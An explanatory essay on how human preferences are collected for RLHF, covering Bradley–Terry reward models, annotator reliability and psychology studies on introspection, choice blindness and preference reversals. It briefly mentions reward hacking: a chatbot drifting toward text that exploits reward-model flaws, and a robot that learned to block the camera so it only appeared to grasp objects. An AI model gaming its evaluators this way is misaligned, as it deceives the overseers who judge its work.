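# Eliciting human preferences for machine learning: the gap between having a preference and stating it

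## How does a machine learn from human comparisons, and what can be lost on the way?

Companies train AI chatbots partly on the judgements of annotators, people paid to evaluate what a model has written. The usual task is a pairwise comparison, in which the annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Elicitation is the wider term for any procedure that gets a person to express a preference, from this two-way choice to a long interview. All such procedures face the same difficulty: people can have a preference without being able to state it, and they can state a preference that they did not have until someone asked.

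*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes a comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt was "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL, an early model from Google, replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 replied that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised checking the latest sources because political positions can change. The annotator chose GPT-4's response.

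### From one choice to a trained model

The annotator could have preferred the winning response for several reasons. The most obvious is that the annotator knew Zuma had left office in 2018 and picked the right name, but the full sentence, the caution about dates or the length may also have appealed. The record is the same in every case: a prompt, a response that won and a response that lost. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of the standard method, because the label leaves out which qualities decided the choice and how much each one counted. A learning system has to infer this from other, similar pairs. It can separate the effect of accuracy from that of length only if the dataset has plenty of pairs in which a short correct answer beat a long wrong one.

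The strength of the preference is usually lost too. In Anthropic's early work on chatbots, annotators compared two responses on an eight-point scale, from one being much better to the other being much better, with no option for a tie. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training from human feedback, notes that the developers then reduced each rating to a winner and a loser. The winner may also be a bad response, since it only has to be better than the other one and sometimes both are wrong.

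A dataset of human comparisons can leave out the cases in which people could not compare the options. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled learning from comparisons up to modern neural networks. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They could pick a clip, call the two equally good, or say they were unable to compare them. A pick put the whole weight of the label on one clip, and a tie split the weight evenly. The researchers left the "unable to compare" answers out of the database.

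Developers use the labels to train a reward model, which scores outputs. They often start from an existing language model and, as Liu and colleagues describe, replace its final layer with one that produces a single number. Training adjusts the model until the response people chose in each pair tends to get the higher score. The reward model can then score responses that no annotator has read. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their system's interactions with its environment.

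The next step is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error at earning a reward. The chatbot, usually already trained on responses that people wrote, produces new responses. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the chatbot's behaviour moves away from where it started. Without this penalty, the chatbot may drift towards text that exploits flaws in the reward model. The whole procedure, from labels to trained chatbot, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

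Developers still collect such data. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists "preference selection" among the tasks of paid workers. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data among the ingredients of the Gemini 3 Pro family. Customers can also tune Gemini models on their own records, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred one (Google Cloud, *About preference tuning for Gemini models*). Lambert reports that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest systems. He also reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with its full human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it.

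### The Bradley–Terry formula

Training a reward model requires a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of an online course, builds it up from a simple idea. Suppose each response has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. A response of strength 3 then beats a response of strength 1 three times in four. A neural network naturally outputs numbers that can be negative as well as positive, so the strength becomes exp(r), where r can be any number. For two responses A and B to one prompt, this gives:

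P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P(A over B) is the probability that an annotator chooses A. The scores of the two responses are r_A and r_B, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Dividing the top and bottom of the middle expression by exp(r_A) gives the one on the right, which depends only on the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, exp(0) is 1 and the probability is 1/2, or 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, exp(−1) is about 0.37 and the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. Scores of 4 and 3 give the same 73% as scores of 104 and 103, so a reward model's score is meaningful only relative to another score.

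During training, each pair adds a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the formula assigned to the annotator's choice.

| Winner's score minus loser's score | Probability of the annotator's choice | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

A one-point difference in scores raises the penalty more when the prediction is wrong than it lowers it when the prediction is right. Over many judgements of the same pair, the total penalty is lowest when the predicted probability that an option wins equals the share of people who chose it, so a difference of 1 fits best only if about 73% of people chose the higher-scoring option.

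This formula assumes that each response has a single hidden score, which limits the preferences it can represent. If people pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the scores in each pair differ by 1. A and C then differ by 2, so people must pick A over C 88% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, no set of scores can reproduce all three figures. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general condition that the log odds of the choices, which the score differences represent, must sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Developers fit the formula whether or not this condition holds. When it doesn't, the fitted scores are a compromise and can rank responses in the opposite order from the one people would give on reflection.

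One can use the formula without believing that human values come as a single number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats the score as a local approximation that stands for whatever aspects of the sampled responses the annotators relied on. Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

The formula also assumes that mistakes are random, as does an older model by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, which uses a bell-shaped error. Random mistakes average out as judgements accumulate, but Christiano and colleagues still had to adjust for them. Under the formula, the error rate shrinks towards zero as one clip becomes plainly better, whereas real people keep making mistakes at some constant rate. The researchers therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, which caps the predicted probability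 that the person picks the better clip at 95%, however large the difference.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, argues that the problem goes beyond random noise. The usual pipeline relies on one annotation per pair, which assumes that another annotator or another framing of the question would give interchangeable results. If the framing biases many people in the same direction, collecting more data of the same kind only repeats the bias.

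Scores can also fit the comparisons well despite such an error. Suppose B is better than A by 1 point on careful consideration, but hurried annotators in effect give A a bonus of 1.5 points for its familiar format. A then leads by half a point and wins 62% of comparisons. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that Bradley–Terry scores can perfectly represent consistent habits, such as favouring familiar formats or concise answers, even though these habits don't reflect what people would prefer after thinking about it.

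### Why developers ask for comparisons

The alternative to learning from comparisons is to write down what good behaviour is, which is hard to do well for many tasks. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the work with video clips, compares the two approaches. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula, which multiplied the robot's backward roll by a factor that rose with height and two other measurements. The robot trained on this formula also flipped, but much less elegantly.

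People can also teach a machine by demonstration, but this works badly for a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. Christiano and colleagues aimed at tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want without necessarily being able to show it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The paper allows exceptions such as yes-or-no questions, where checking the bare answer may be no easier than finding it. It argues that asking for an explanation as well restores the advantage, since an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers, working on chatbots, similarly expected human feedback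 to help most with intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate".

The advantage lasts only as long as people can tell good behaviour from bad. OpenAI reported that a robot meant to grasp objects learned instead to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators judge depth. This improved the labels without changing the learning algorithm.

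### Four ways of stating a preference

The least a developer can ask of an annotator is to choose between two responses. The annotator who preferred the Ramaphosa answer could instead have scored each response from 1 to 5, but scoring is harder because it requires applying the same scale to every response. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people than scores in some domains, and equally useful for learning. Giving a reason is harder still, because the annotator has to work out which feature made the difference, such as the correct name or the caution about dates. Writing a general rule is the hardest. The backflip formula took two hours and covered only a single trick. A rule for short factual answers would have to settle how much caution is worth, including for questions the writer has never seen.

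Developers mix these methods. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes some projects that had people rank several responses, others that had them score responses from 1 to 5 and then rank them, and others that had them only choose between two. People can also write critiques, though Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* that developers seldom use them extensively.

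Rules mostly come from the developer, not the annotator. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task. Anthropic's researchers asked annotators to choose the more helpful and honest response and told them that "lying isn't helpful". OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were pages long.

More demanding forms of feedback are attractive because they can carry more information. A choice between two responses conveys at most one bit, while a stated reason could reveal whether accuracy or length decided the choice, but only if the annotator knows which it was.

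### Three gaps between a preference and its record

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write that developers who treat a label as a preference assume that the person has a preference about the responses, that the task captures it, and that combining the answers of people who disagree recovers the truth. Ghafouri and colleagues think this is plausible where one response is clearly better, but much less so for questions of value.

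Sometimes a person has a preference but cannot explain it, as with the backflip. The choice may still be sound, but anything that depends on the explanation, such as a written reason or a rule, is less reliable.

Sometimes a person has a preference but the question distorts it, and the remedy is to ask a better question. A forced choice leaves no way to report a tie, and time pressure encourages snap judgements. A word such as "helpful" may mean something different to the annotator than to the person who wrote the task.

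Sometimes a person has no preference until someone asks. Many people then build one from whatever considerations come to mind, so a different setting can produce a different answer. This constructed preference still holds some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks A in 75% of settings has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view at all, as when an annotator has to rate a routine greeting, and it holds no information about what the person values.

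Suppose A and B each win half of their comparisons with each other. Everyone may find the two equally good, half the annotators may strongly prefer A and the other half B, or nobody may care and everyone may click at random. Bradley–Terry scores cannot distinguish these cases, because the difference between the two scores is 0 in all three.

Asking people again helps with some of this. Reliability is the consistency of a judgement. Test–retest reliability is how often the same person gives the same answer when asked again, and inter-annotator agreement is how often different people give the same answer. Validity is whether the judgement measures what the developer wants to measure. Random clicking lowers test–retest reliability, but misreading the question may not. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Given two replies to someone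 in distress, such an annotator might choose the one with more facts over the one with more comfort, and choose it again a month later. The answers are reliable and reflect a real preference about how informative a reply is, but they are not a valid measure of helpfulness if the developer had emotional support in mind. Repeating the question will never reveal this mismatch. Finding it takes other methods, such as comparing how different groups respond to the same items or asking annotators what they took the word to mean.

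## Why can people choose but not explain their choice?

Asking annotators to explain a choice is useful only if they know why they made it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied whether people do, using stockings, jam, posters, photographs and, more recently, pairs of AI responses. People are often wrong about their reasons, though probably less often than the most famous studies suggested.

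### Four identical pairs of stockings

In a bargain store near Ann Arbor, Michigan, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four pairs of nylon stockings and asked shoppers which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but almost nobody noticed. *Knowing Why*, a chapter of *Strangers to Ourselves* (Wilson, 2002), reports that 12% of shoppers chose the leftmost pair, 17% the second, 31% the third and 40% the rightmost. Asked why, shoppers typically cited a feature such as a better knit, and nobody mentioned position. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, all but one said no. The exception was a psychology student who had just learned about order effects and had picked the second pair.

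Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reported this study of 52 people and several others in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In another, 81 students memorised word pairs, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tasks, learning the related words raised the frequency of the expected answer (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the word pairs, but almost none gave them as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

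People also named causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from a John Updike novel, but left out a description of a baby's messy crib for some of them. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have "little or no direct introspective access" to the thinking behind their judgements. On their account, people explain a judgement by applying a theory of what usually causes such a reaction, much as an onlooker would, rather than by remembering what went on in their minds. Someone explaining a preference for a pair of stockings might therefore cite its quality rather than its position on the right, because quality is a more plausible reason. Such explanations will still be correct whenever the real cause is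 noticeable and plausible, so a correct explanation doesn't prove that the person found it by introspection.

### How much of the claim survives

Nisbett and Wilson had reservations about their own evidence. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The hidden influence may also have been only one of several causes, so someone who named a different one could have been right. And because people answered questions after choosing, the studies can't show that they would fail even if coached to watch their own thinking as it happened.

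Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, make a more specific objection, which they credit to earlier critics. Suppose a shopper examines the stockings from left to right and switches to each new pair that seems no worse than the last. If the pairs are identical, she always ends up with the one on the far right. She was comparing quality, as she says, and position mattered only because it set the order. Newell and Shanks liken her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced that choice. Nisbett and Wilson never asked shoppers whether they had compared the pairs in sequence.

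This objection defends the shopper's account of her method, but the reason she gave, that her pair had a better knit, was still false. A developer who reads annotators' reasons wants to know which features of a response made it win, and the shoppers answered that kind of question wrongly, however they reached their decision. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper on the stockings study, argues that sceptics have confused the decision process with the psychological causes behind it. Shoppers might be able to observe the process without knowing the causes, which are usually what the question "why?" on an annotation form is meant to elicit.

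The position effect is less reliable than its fame suggests. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* cites a 2006 replication with mixed results and several studies using other items, from chewing gum to artworks, in which people favoured the middle. Nisbett and Wilson's argument doesn't require a bias to the right, but it does require some influence that people fail to report.

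Wilson later gave up part of the claim. According to the 1977 paper, people have no direct access to their mental processes. Its defenders replied to critics that people know the contents of their minds, such as a current thought or memory, but not the processes that produce them. In his 2002 book, Wilson agreed with critics that this distinction was hard to maintain. A thought that leads to another thought is both a content and a step in a process. He proposed instead that people have no direct access to unconscious causes of their responses, but do have it when conscious thinking causes the response. A customer who orders a chicken sandwich after thinking it would be healthier than a burger may well know why they chose it. Wilson wrote that the original argument "was wrong" about such cases.

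He still defended the rest of his view. In one of his studies, students recorded their mood every day for five weeks and then judged what had affected it. Strangers who guessed what affects a typical student's mood were just as accurate. Newell and Shanks, however, cite other research in which people predicted their own responses better than observers could.

The most thorough recent test suggests that people can report what drove their choices fairly well. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies with 1,144 people. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, each with nine listed attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the same weights from the choices alone. The average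 correlation between a participant's reported and estimated weights, where 1 is a perfect linear match, was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films.

About half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without those participants. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices, which suggests they weren't merely inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

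The main difference from the stockings study is that Morris and colleagues showed participants a list of factors, such as traffic noise, in every round, so nobody had to discover that these might matter. An annotator comparing two blocks of text has to notice for herself that one is more cautious or better organised. The results are therefore better evidence for asking people to weigh named qualities over many choices than for asking an open "why?" after one. They also can't reveal an influence that the researchers left off the list.

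People may also recognise how they judge even when they cannot state it. Newell and Shanks describe a study of family doctors who had made prescribing decisions for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts showing how much weight different doctors had given to each piece of information, and picked the three that looked most like their own. The right chart was among the three 48% of the time, against 25% by chance. The doctors' insight was far from perfect, but in earlier work people had shown much more insight on this kind of test than when asked to state their weights.

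### When giving reasons changes the preference

Asking people for reasons can change their choice, as well as produce wrong reasons. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who did not. In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups chose courses less in line with expert opinion than a control group did.

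Wilson and Schooler give a different explanation for each result. Evaluating everything made the courses seem more alike to the students, while analysing reasons drew their attention to the wrong criteria. Wilson later illustrated the second explanation with the example of someone looking at a Monet painting. The person's first reaction is favourable, for reasons that are hard to express. When asked to explain it, the person finds it easiest to say that some of the colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is a dull subject. These remarks imply a less favourable judgement, which the person adopts, at least for a while. Features that are easy to put into words have come to influence the judgement more, at the expense of whatever produced the first reaction.

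Expert opinion is a weak standard for judging such a change. A student who likes a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a mistake, and the "experts" on courses were other students who had evaluated those courses. For AI responses, whether the standard is fair depends on the quality being judged. A doctor's opinion is a good test of whether a medical answer is correct, but not of whether an anxious patient would find its tone comforting.

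Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept this objection in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* and use a better standard, whether people stay happy with what they chose. Forty-three women at the University of Virginia each looked at five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, two of them captioned photographs of cats. Half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them then rated the posters and were unexpectedly offered one to take home, which they chose while the experimenter was out of the room.

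Of the 21 women in the control group, 20 (95%) took an art poster, compared with only 14 of the 22 (64%) who had given reasons. About 25 days later, a caller who didn't know which group they had been in asked whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up, how much they liked it and how much they would sell it for. The women who had given reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied. On the day they chose, the two groups had rated their chosen posters equally highly, which fits the idea that giving reasons changed the women's preferences only temporarily.

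The study is small. If the reason-givers had chosen in the same proportions as the control group, about seven more of them would have taken an art poster. Those who gave reasons and still took an art poster were also less satisfied than the control group, averaging −0.10 against 0.23 on a scale where 0 is the average for everyone. The proposed explanation, that people regretted their choice because reasons had led them to the wrong poster, doesn't account for this difference. With so few people it may be chance, but giving reasons may also make people less satisfied with a choice that it doesn't change.

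Wilson and colleagues cite several other experiments in which giving reasons changed people's attitudes, but the reviews they cite are all by Wilson and his collaborators. In an earlier study of political attitudes, giving reasons changed the views of people who knew little about politics but not the views of knowledgeable people, apparently because the reasons that came to their minds agreed with what they already felt. If the same holds for AI responses, writing a reason would change a programmer's judgement of code less than a casual annotator's judgement of a poem.

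The jam and poster studies support a narrow claim about what happens when people with little expertise have to put a matter of taste into words. They don't show that people choose better without thinking. A bolder theory held that people make complex decisions, such as which car to buy, better when they stop thinking about them and let the unconscious decide. *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious* reports a series of experiments that failed to find this benefit, and Newell and Shanks doubt that it exists.

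### Defending a choice one did not make

A third line of research tests whether people notice when someone attributes the wrong choice to them. In the original experiment, which Petter Johansson and colleagues published in 2005, participants looked at two photographs of women's faces and said which they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, which recounts the experiment, 87% of the swaps went undetected at the time and 70% were still undetected at the end. Some participants justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had, and others with features missing from the face in their hand. Psychologists call this failure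 to notice the swap "choice blindness".

Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that other researchers have found choice blindness many times, and with more than faces. How often people notice a swap depends heavily on the materials. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34% of swaps when the faces were neutral and 18% when the faces were sad.

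Choice blindness experiments usually count a swap as undetected if the participant says nothing, but a person can notice and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often this happens. In their first experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs, and in eight of 30 rounds the screen then showed the one they had rejected. Participants reported about 56% of the swaps. The researchers then told them about the swaps and asked them to mark the swapped pairs on a sheet showing all 30. Participants correctly marked 115 of the 138 swaps they had not reported, and seldom marked a pair that hadn't been swapped. In a second experiment, with black-and-white faces, 23 people marked only 20 of 68 unreported swaps. Across both experiments, participants identified about two-thirds of the swaps they had not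 reported. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, were also larger after a swap, whether or not they had mentioned it.

Ten people in the first experiment never mentioned the swaps. Nine of them had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen. One participant exclaimed "Huh? I did not choose that" and then explained the choice anyway.

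People who mark a swap afterwards may not have noticed it at the time, since they have just learned about the trick and may reconstruct where it happened. The memory test also misses swaps that people did notice. In the experiment with faces, participants later marked only about half of the swaps they had reported. The results also don't transfer directly to the original card trick, where the participant has no computer error to blame. Still, Grassi and colleagues show that staying silent is poor evidence that someone missed the swap, so the 87% figure probably overstates how often people failed to notice. Their results don't make the stated reasons more credible, because a person who sees the mistake and politely explains it anyway is still giving reasons for preferring something they rejected.

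### Swapped AI responses

Wu ran a version of this experiment on the task that annotators do. He recruited 50 paid participants through Prolific and gave each of them 20 pairs of AI responses from a public Anthropic dataset. They read both responses side by side and picked the better one. Less than a second later, a new page showed a single response under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and on half of the trials they had to write a justification. On four trials per person, 200 in all, the page showed the response they had rejected. The response was not labeled A or B, and participants could not look back at the pair.

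Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), leaving 91% undetected. Wu then had AI models judge which of the two responses each justification seemed to describe, and checked their classifications by hand.

| What the participant wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Gave reasons that matched the response they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
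| Gave reasons that matched the response they had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Gave only general praise, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

The responses in one pair were about why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the response that explained the link with Venus. The next page showed the other response, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this response for its "specific and accurate information" and gave the statement about brightness as an example.

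Choice blindness suggests cases like this, but they make up only about a fifth of the swaps. Participants more often gave reasons that matched their original choice. Grassi and colleagues counted a clear reference to the original picture as a report of the swap, while Wu required participants to say outright that the response was the wrong one. Under Grassi and colleagues' looser rule, up to 87 of Wu's 200 swaps (44%) might have counted as detected. Nine participants who had not objected to any of the four swaps also described the trick in a final questionnaire. They may have noticed at the time and kept quiet, as many people did in the pupil experiments, or they may have worked it out later.

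The 91% is also less precise than Wu's margin of 86% to 94% suggests, because the margin was calculated as if the 200 swaps were independent, when each person supplied four of them. All 18 objections came from 11 people, so a different group of 50 could have produced a noticeably different figure. The choices may also often have been close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on the original pairs only 56% of the time. Someone who barely preferred one response has little reason to object when shown the other.

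Wu's 91% can't serve as an estimate of how many labels are wrong, because the experiment swapped participants' choices after they had clicked. Annotation platforms don't do this, and in ordinary work the original click goes into the dataset. Wu argues that it makes no difference whether silent participants noticed the swap, since an annotator who doesn't object produces the same corrupted data either way, but that would be true only if platforms swapped choices too. The experiment also didn't test whether the original click was right, or whether the person would make the same choice again. A participant might have chosen the Venus explanation for an excellent reason and then, seeing only the other response, praised that one to fill the box. This limit matters for Wu's separate experiments on how reward models and AI judges cope with altered choices. The experiment does show that people will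 readily write a plausible justification for a response they turned down.

### What a written reason is good for

Some annotation forms require a sentence or two of explanation with each choice, which a developer can use to check whether the annotator read the responses. This would have caught the Lucifer justification, because its details appear only in the rejected response. General praise can't be checked this way, and Wu found that justifications written after an undetected swap were indistinguishable from genuine ones in length and writing time.

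A reason can also point to facts that the developer can verify. Suppose the annotator who preferred GPT-4's answer about the South African president wrote that it named the right person. The developer can confirm that it did, which is useful even if accuracy didn't decide the choice. Only the annotator's choices on other pairs can show whether accuracy was decisive, and stated reasons are an easy source of ideas about what to vary in those pairs.

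Developers can infer very little from what annotators leave out of their explanations. The shoppers didn't mention position even though it affected their choices, and annotators who never mention length may still have been influenced by it. A model trained to imitate the explanations would leave out the same factors, because it would learn which reasons people consider respectable, and these may not be the reasons for their choices.

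The order of questions on the form also matters. In the poster study, participants wrote their reasons before they chose, so the reasons could affect which poster they took home. None of these studies tested this with AI responses, and writing the reasons first might well help when a question has a checkable answer. For matters of taste, it seems safer to record the choice before asking for a reason. Even then, annotators who expect to be asked for a reason may pick the response that is easier to defend.

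## Is there a settled preference to report?

People can give a bad reason for a sound choice, so a mistaken explanation doesn't by itself cast doubt on the choice. But many psychologists doubt the choice as well. In a 1995 article, *The Construction of Preference*, which Ghafouri and colleagues summarise, Paul Slovic argued that people often have no complete ranking of the options in memory. An annotator who picks a response may therefore be forming a preference rather than recalling one.

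### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets such as this one:

| | Chance of winning | Win | Loss | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

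The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. Yet 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% of students never made it.

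Random slips can't account for this. Suppose students have one true ranking of each pair but sometimes slip when choosing or pricing, and let p be the share of cases in which they truly prefer the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that p(1 − p) can then be calculated from how often each of the four combinations of choice and price occurs. This product can't exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half, but the calculation gave 0.295. Even if p were one half, the two kinds of reversal would be equally common, but they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of cases. The students weren't indifferent either, since they reported preferences just as strong when they later reversed as when they didn't.

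Lichtenstein and Slovic think naming a price draws attention to the money. A person starts from the $16 prize and lowers it for the poor odds, but not by enough. On average, the students asked for $3.56 more than the long shots' average return and 7 cents less than the safe bets'. A second experiment, in which 66 students stated the most they would pay for a bet, supports this account. Across 49 pairs, more students priced the long shot above the safe bet when its prize was relatively larger, but the relative size of the prize had no relation to how many chose it. The size of the possible losses affected choices but not prices.

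In a third experiment, 14 men played for real money after long individual instructions. They answered every question three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. Six reversed every time they chose the safe bet, and five did so sometimes.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also released part of an interview with a student who had always chosen a 35-in-36 chance of 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600. His final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. Lichtenstein showed him how she could exploit this by trading with him. He would buy the long shot from her for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and sell that back to her for 401. He would then own neither bet, as at the start, but would have lost 149 points, and she could repeat the trades. He conceded that his answers didn't fit together, but still said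 that he would be happier playing the safe bet and that a lower price for the long shot would not be right for him. Of the 11 participants the researchers pressed this way, nine changed at least one answer and two refused.

The student chose the safe bet all three times and priced the long shot higher all three times. Someone who repeated only one of these questions would have found him perfectly reliable. The conflict appears only when his choices are compared with his prices. A similar conflict can appear when annotators both score AI responses and choose between them.

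### Choices that go in a circle

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky reported people who seemed to have no ranking even within a single method. His five gambles ran from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. Each step lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24. Participants saw the odds as a shaded part of a circle, which made such a small difference hard to see. Some took the bigger prize in each neighbouring pair, but took the better odds when choosing between the two extremes, where the difference was obvious. Their choices therefore formed a cycle, so no gamble ranked first.

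Tversky didn't consider this irrational. As Lichtenstein and Slovic recount his argument, a shortcut such as ignoring small differences saves effort and usually does little harm, because people rarely face situations where it can be exploited.

Later statisticians questioned how many of these circles were real. Tversky had picked eight of 18 volunteers because a first session suggested that they would choose in circles. Each judged every pair 20 times and gave mixed answers, so a circle could appear in the majority choices by chance. When Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985, only one of the eight showed a statistically significant violation. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reconsidered more than 20 studies of people and animals. They found that many of the studies' data fit a decision-maker whose ranking varies from moment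 to moment but is never circular.

Suppose an annotator ranks three responses in the order A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. This annotator picks A over B in two cases out of three, B over C in two out of three, and C over A in two out of three. People's choices can therefore be circular in total even if their preferences are coherent at any given moment. A reward model that uses the Bradley–Terry formula can't represent this circle. The best it can do is give all three responses the same score and predict 50% for every pair.

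### Answers from people with no opinion

In the gambling studies, people at least cared about winning. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, suggested that many people who answer a question may have no view on it. He used a survey of the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some political issues, their answers changed so much that they looked almost random. Converse proposed that the public consisted of one group with fixed opinions and another that answered as if tossing a coin. He later called the second group's answers "non-attitudes".

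If the proposed model is right, everyone who changes sides between the first two interviews belongs to the coin-tossing group, so their second answers should be useless for predicting their third. The model predicted the observed correlations almost perfectly on a question about the government's role in electric power and housing, and came fairly close on the other questions.

The good fit is weaker evidence for non-attitudes than it seems. If 40% of people have fixed opinions and 60% toss a coin, about 70% will give the same answer twice. The same is true if everyone has a weak opinion and gives their usual answer 81.6% of the time.

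| Share of people who give the same answer | 40% fixed, 60% tossing a coin | Everyone has a weak opinion |
|---|---|---|
| In two interviews | 70% | 70% |
| In three interviews | 55% | 55% |
| In four interviews | 47.5% | 44.5% |

The two populations produce identical patterns of answers over three interviews, including among people who change sides, and only slightly different patterns over four, even though most people in the first have no opinion and everyone in the second has one. In 1975, the political scientist Christopher Achen defended a view closer to the second case, arguing that much of the instability in answers came from vague survey questions. Someone with a definite opinion can still answer a vague question differently each time, depending on how they read it.

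### The case for preferences that exist before the question

Lichtenstein and Slovic paired bets with nearly the same average return. If the safe bet had been worth $4 and the long shot 50 cents, both methods would probably have favoured the safe bet. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same allowance for AI responses that clearly differ in quality.

Preferences may also settle with experience. The economist Charles Plott has argued that people have stable underlying preferences, which they discover through practice and feedback. John List's field study *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003) supports this. List gave visitors to a sports-card show one of two similar collectibles at random and offered to swap it for the other. If owning the object made no difference, about half should have swapped. Inexperienced traders rarely did, but close to half of the experienced ones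 did.

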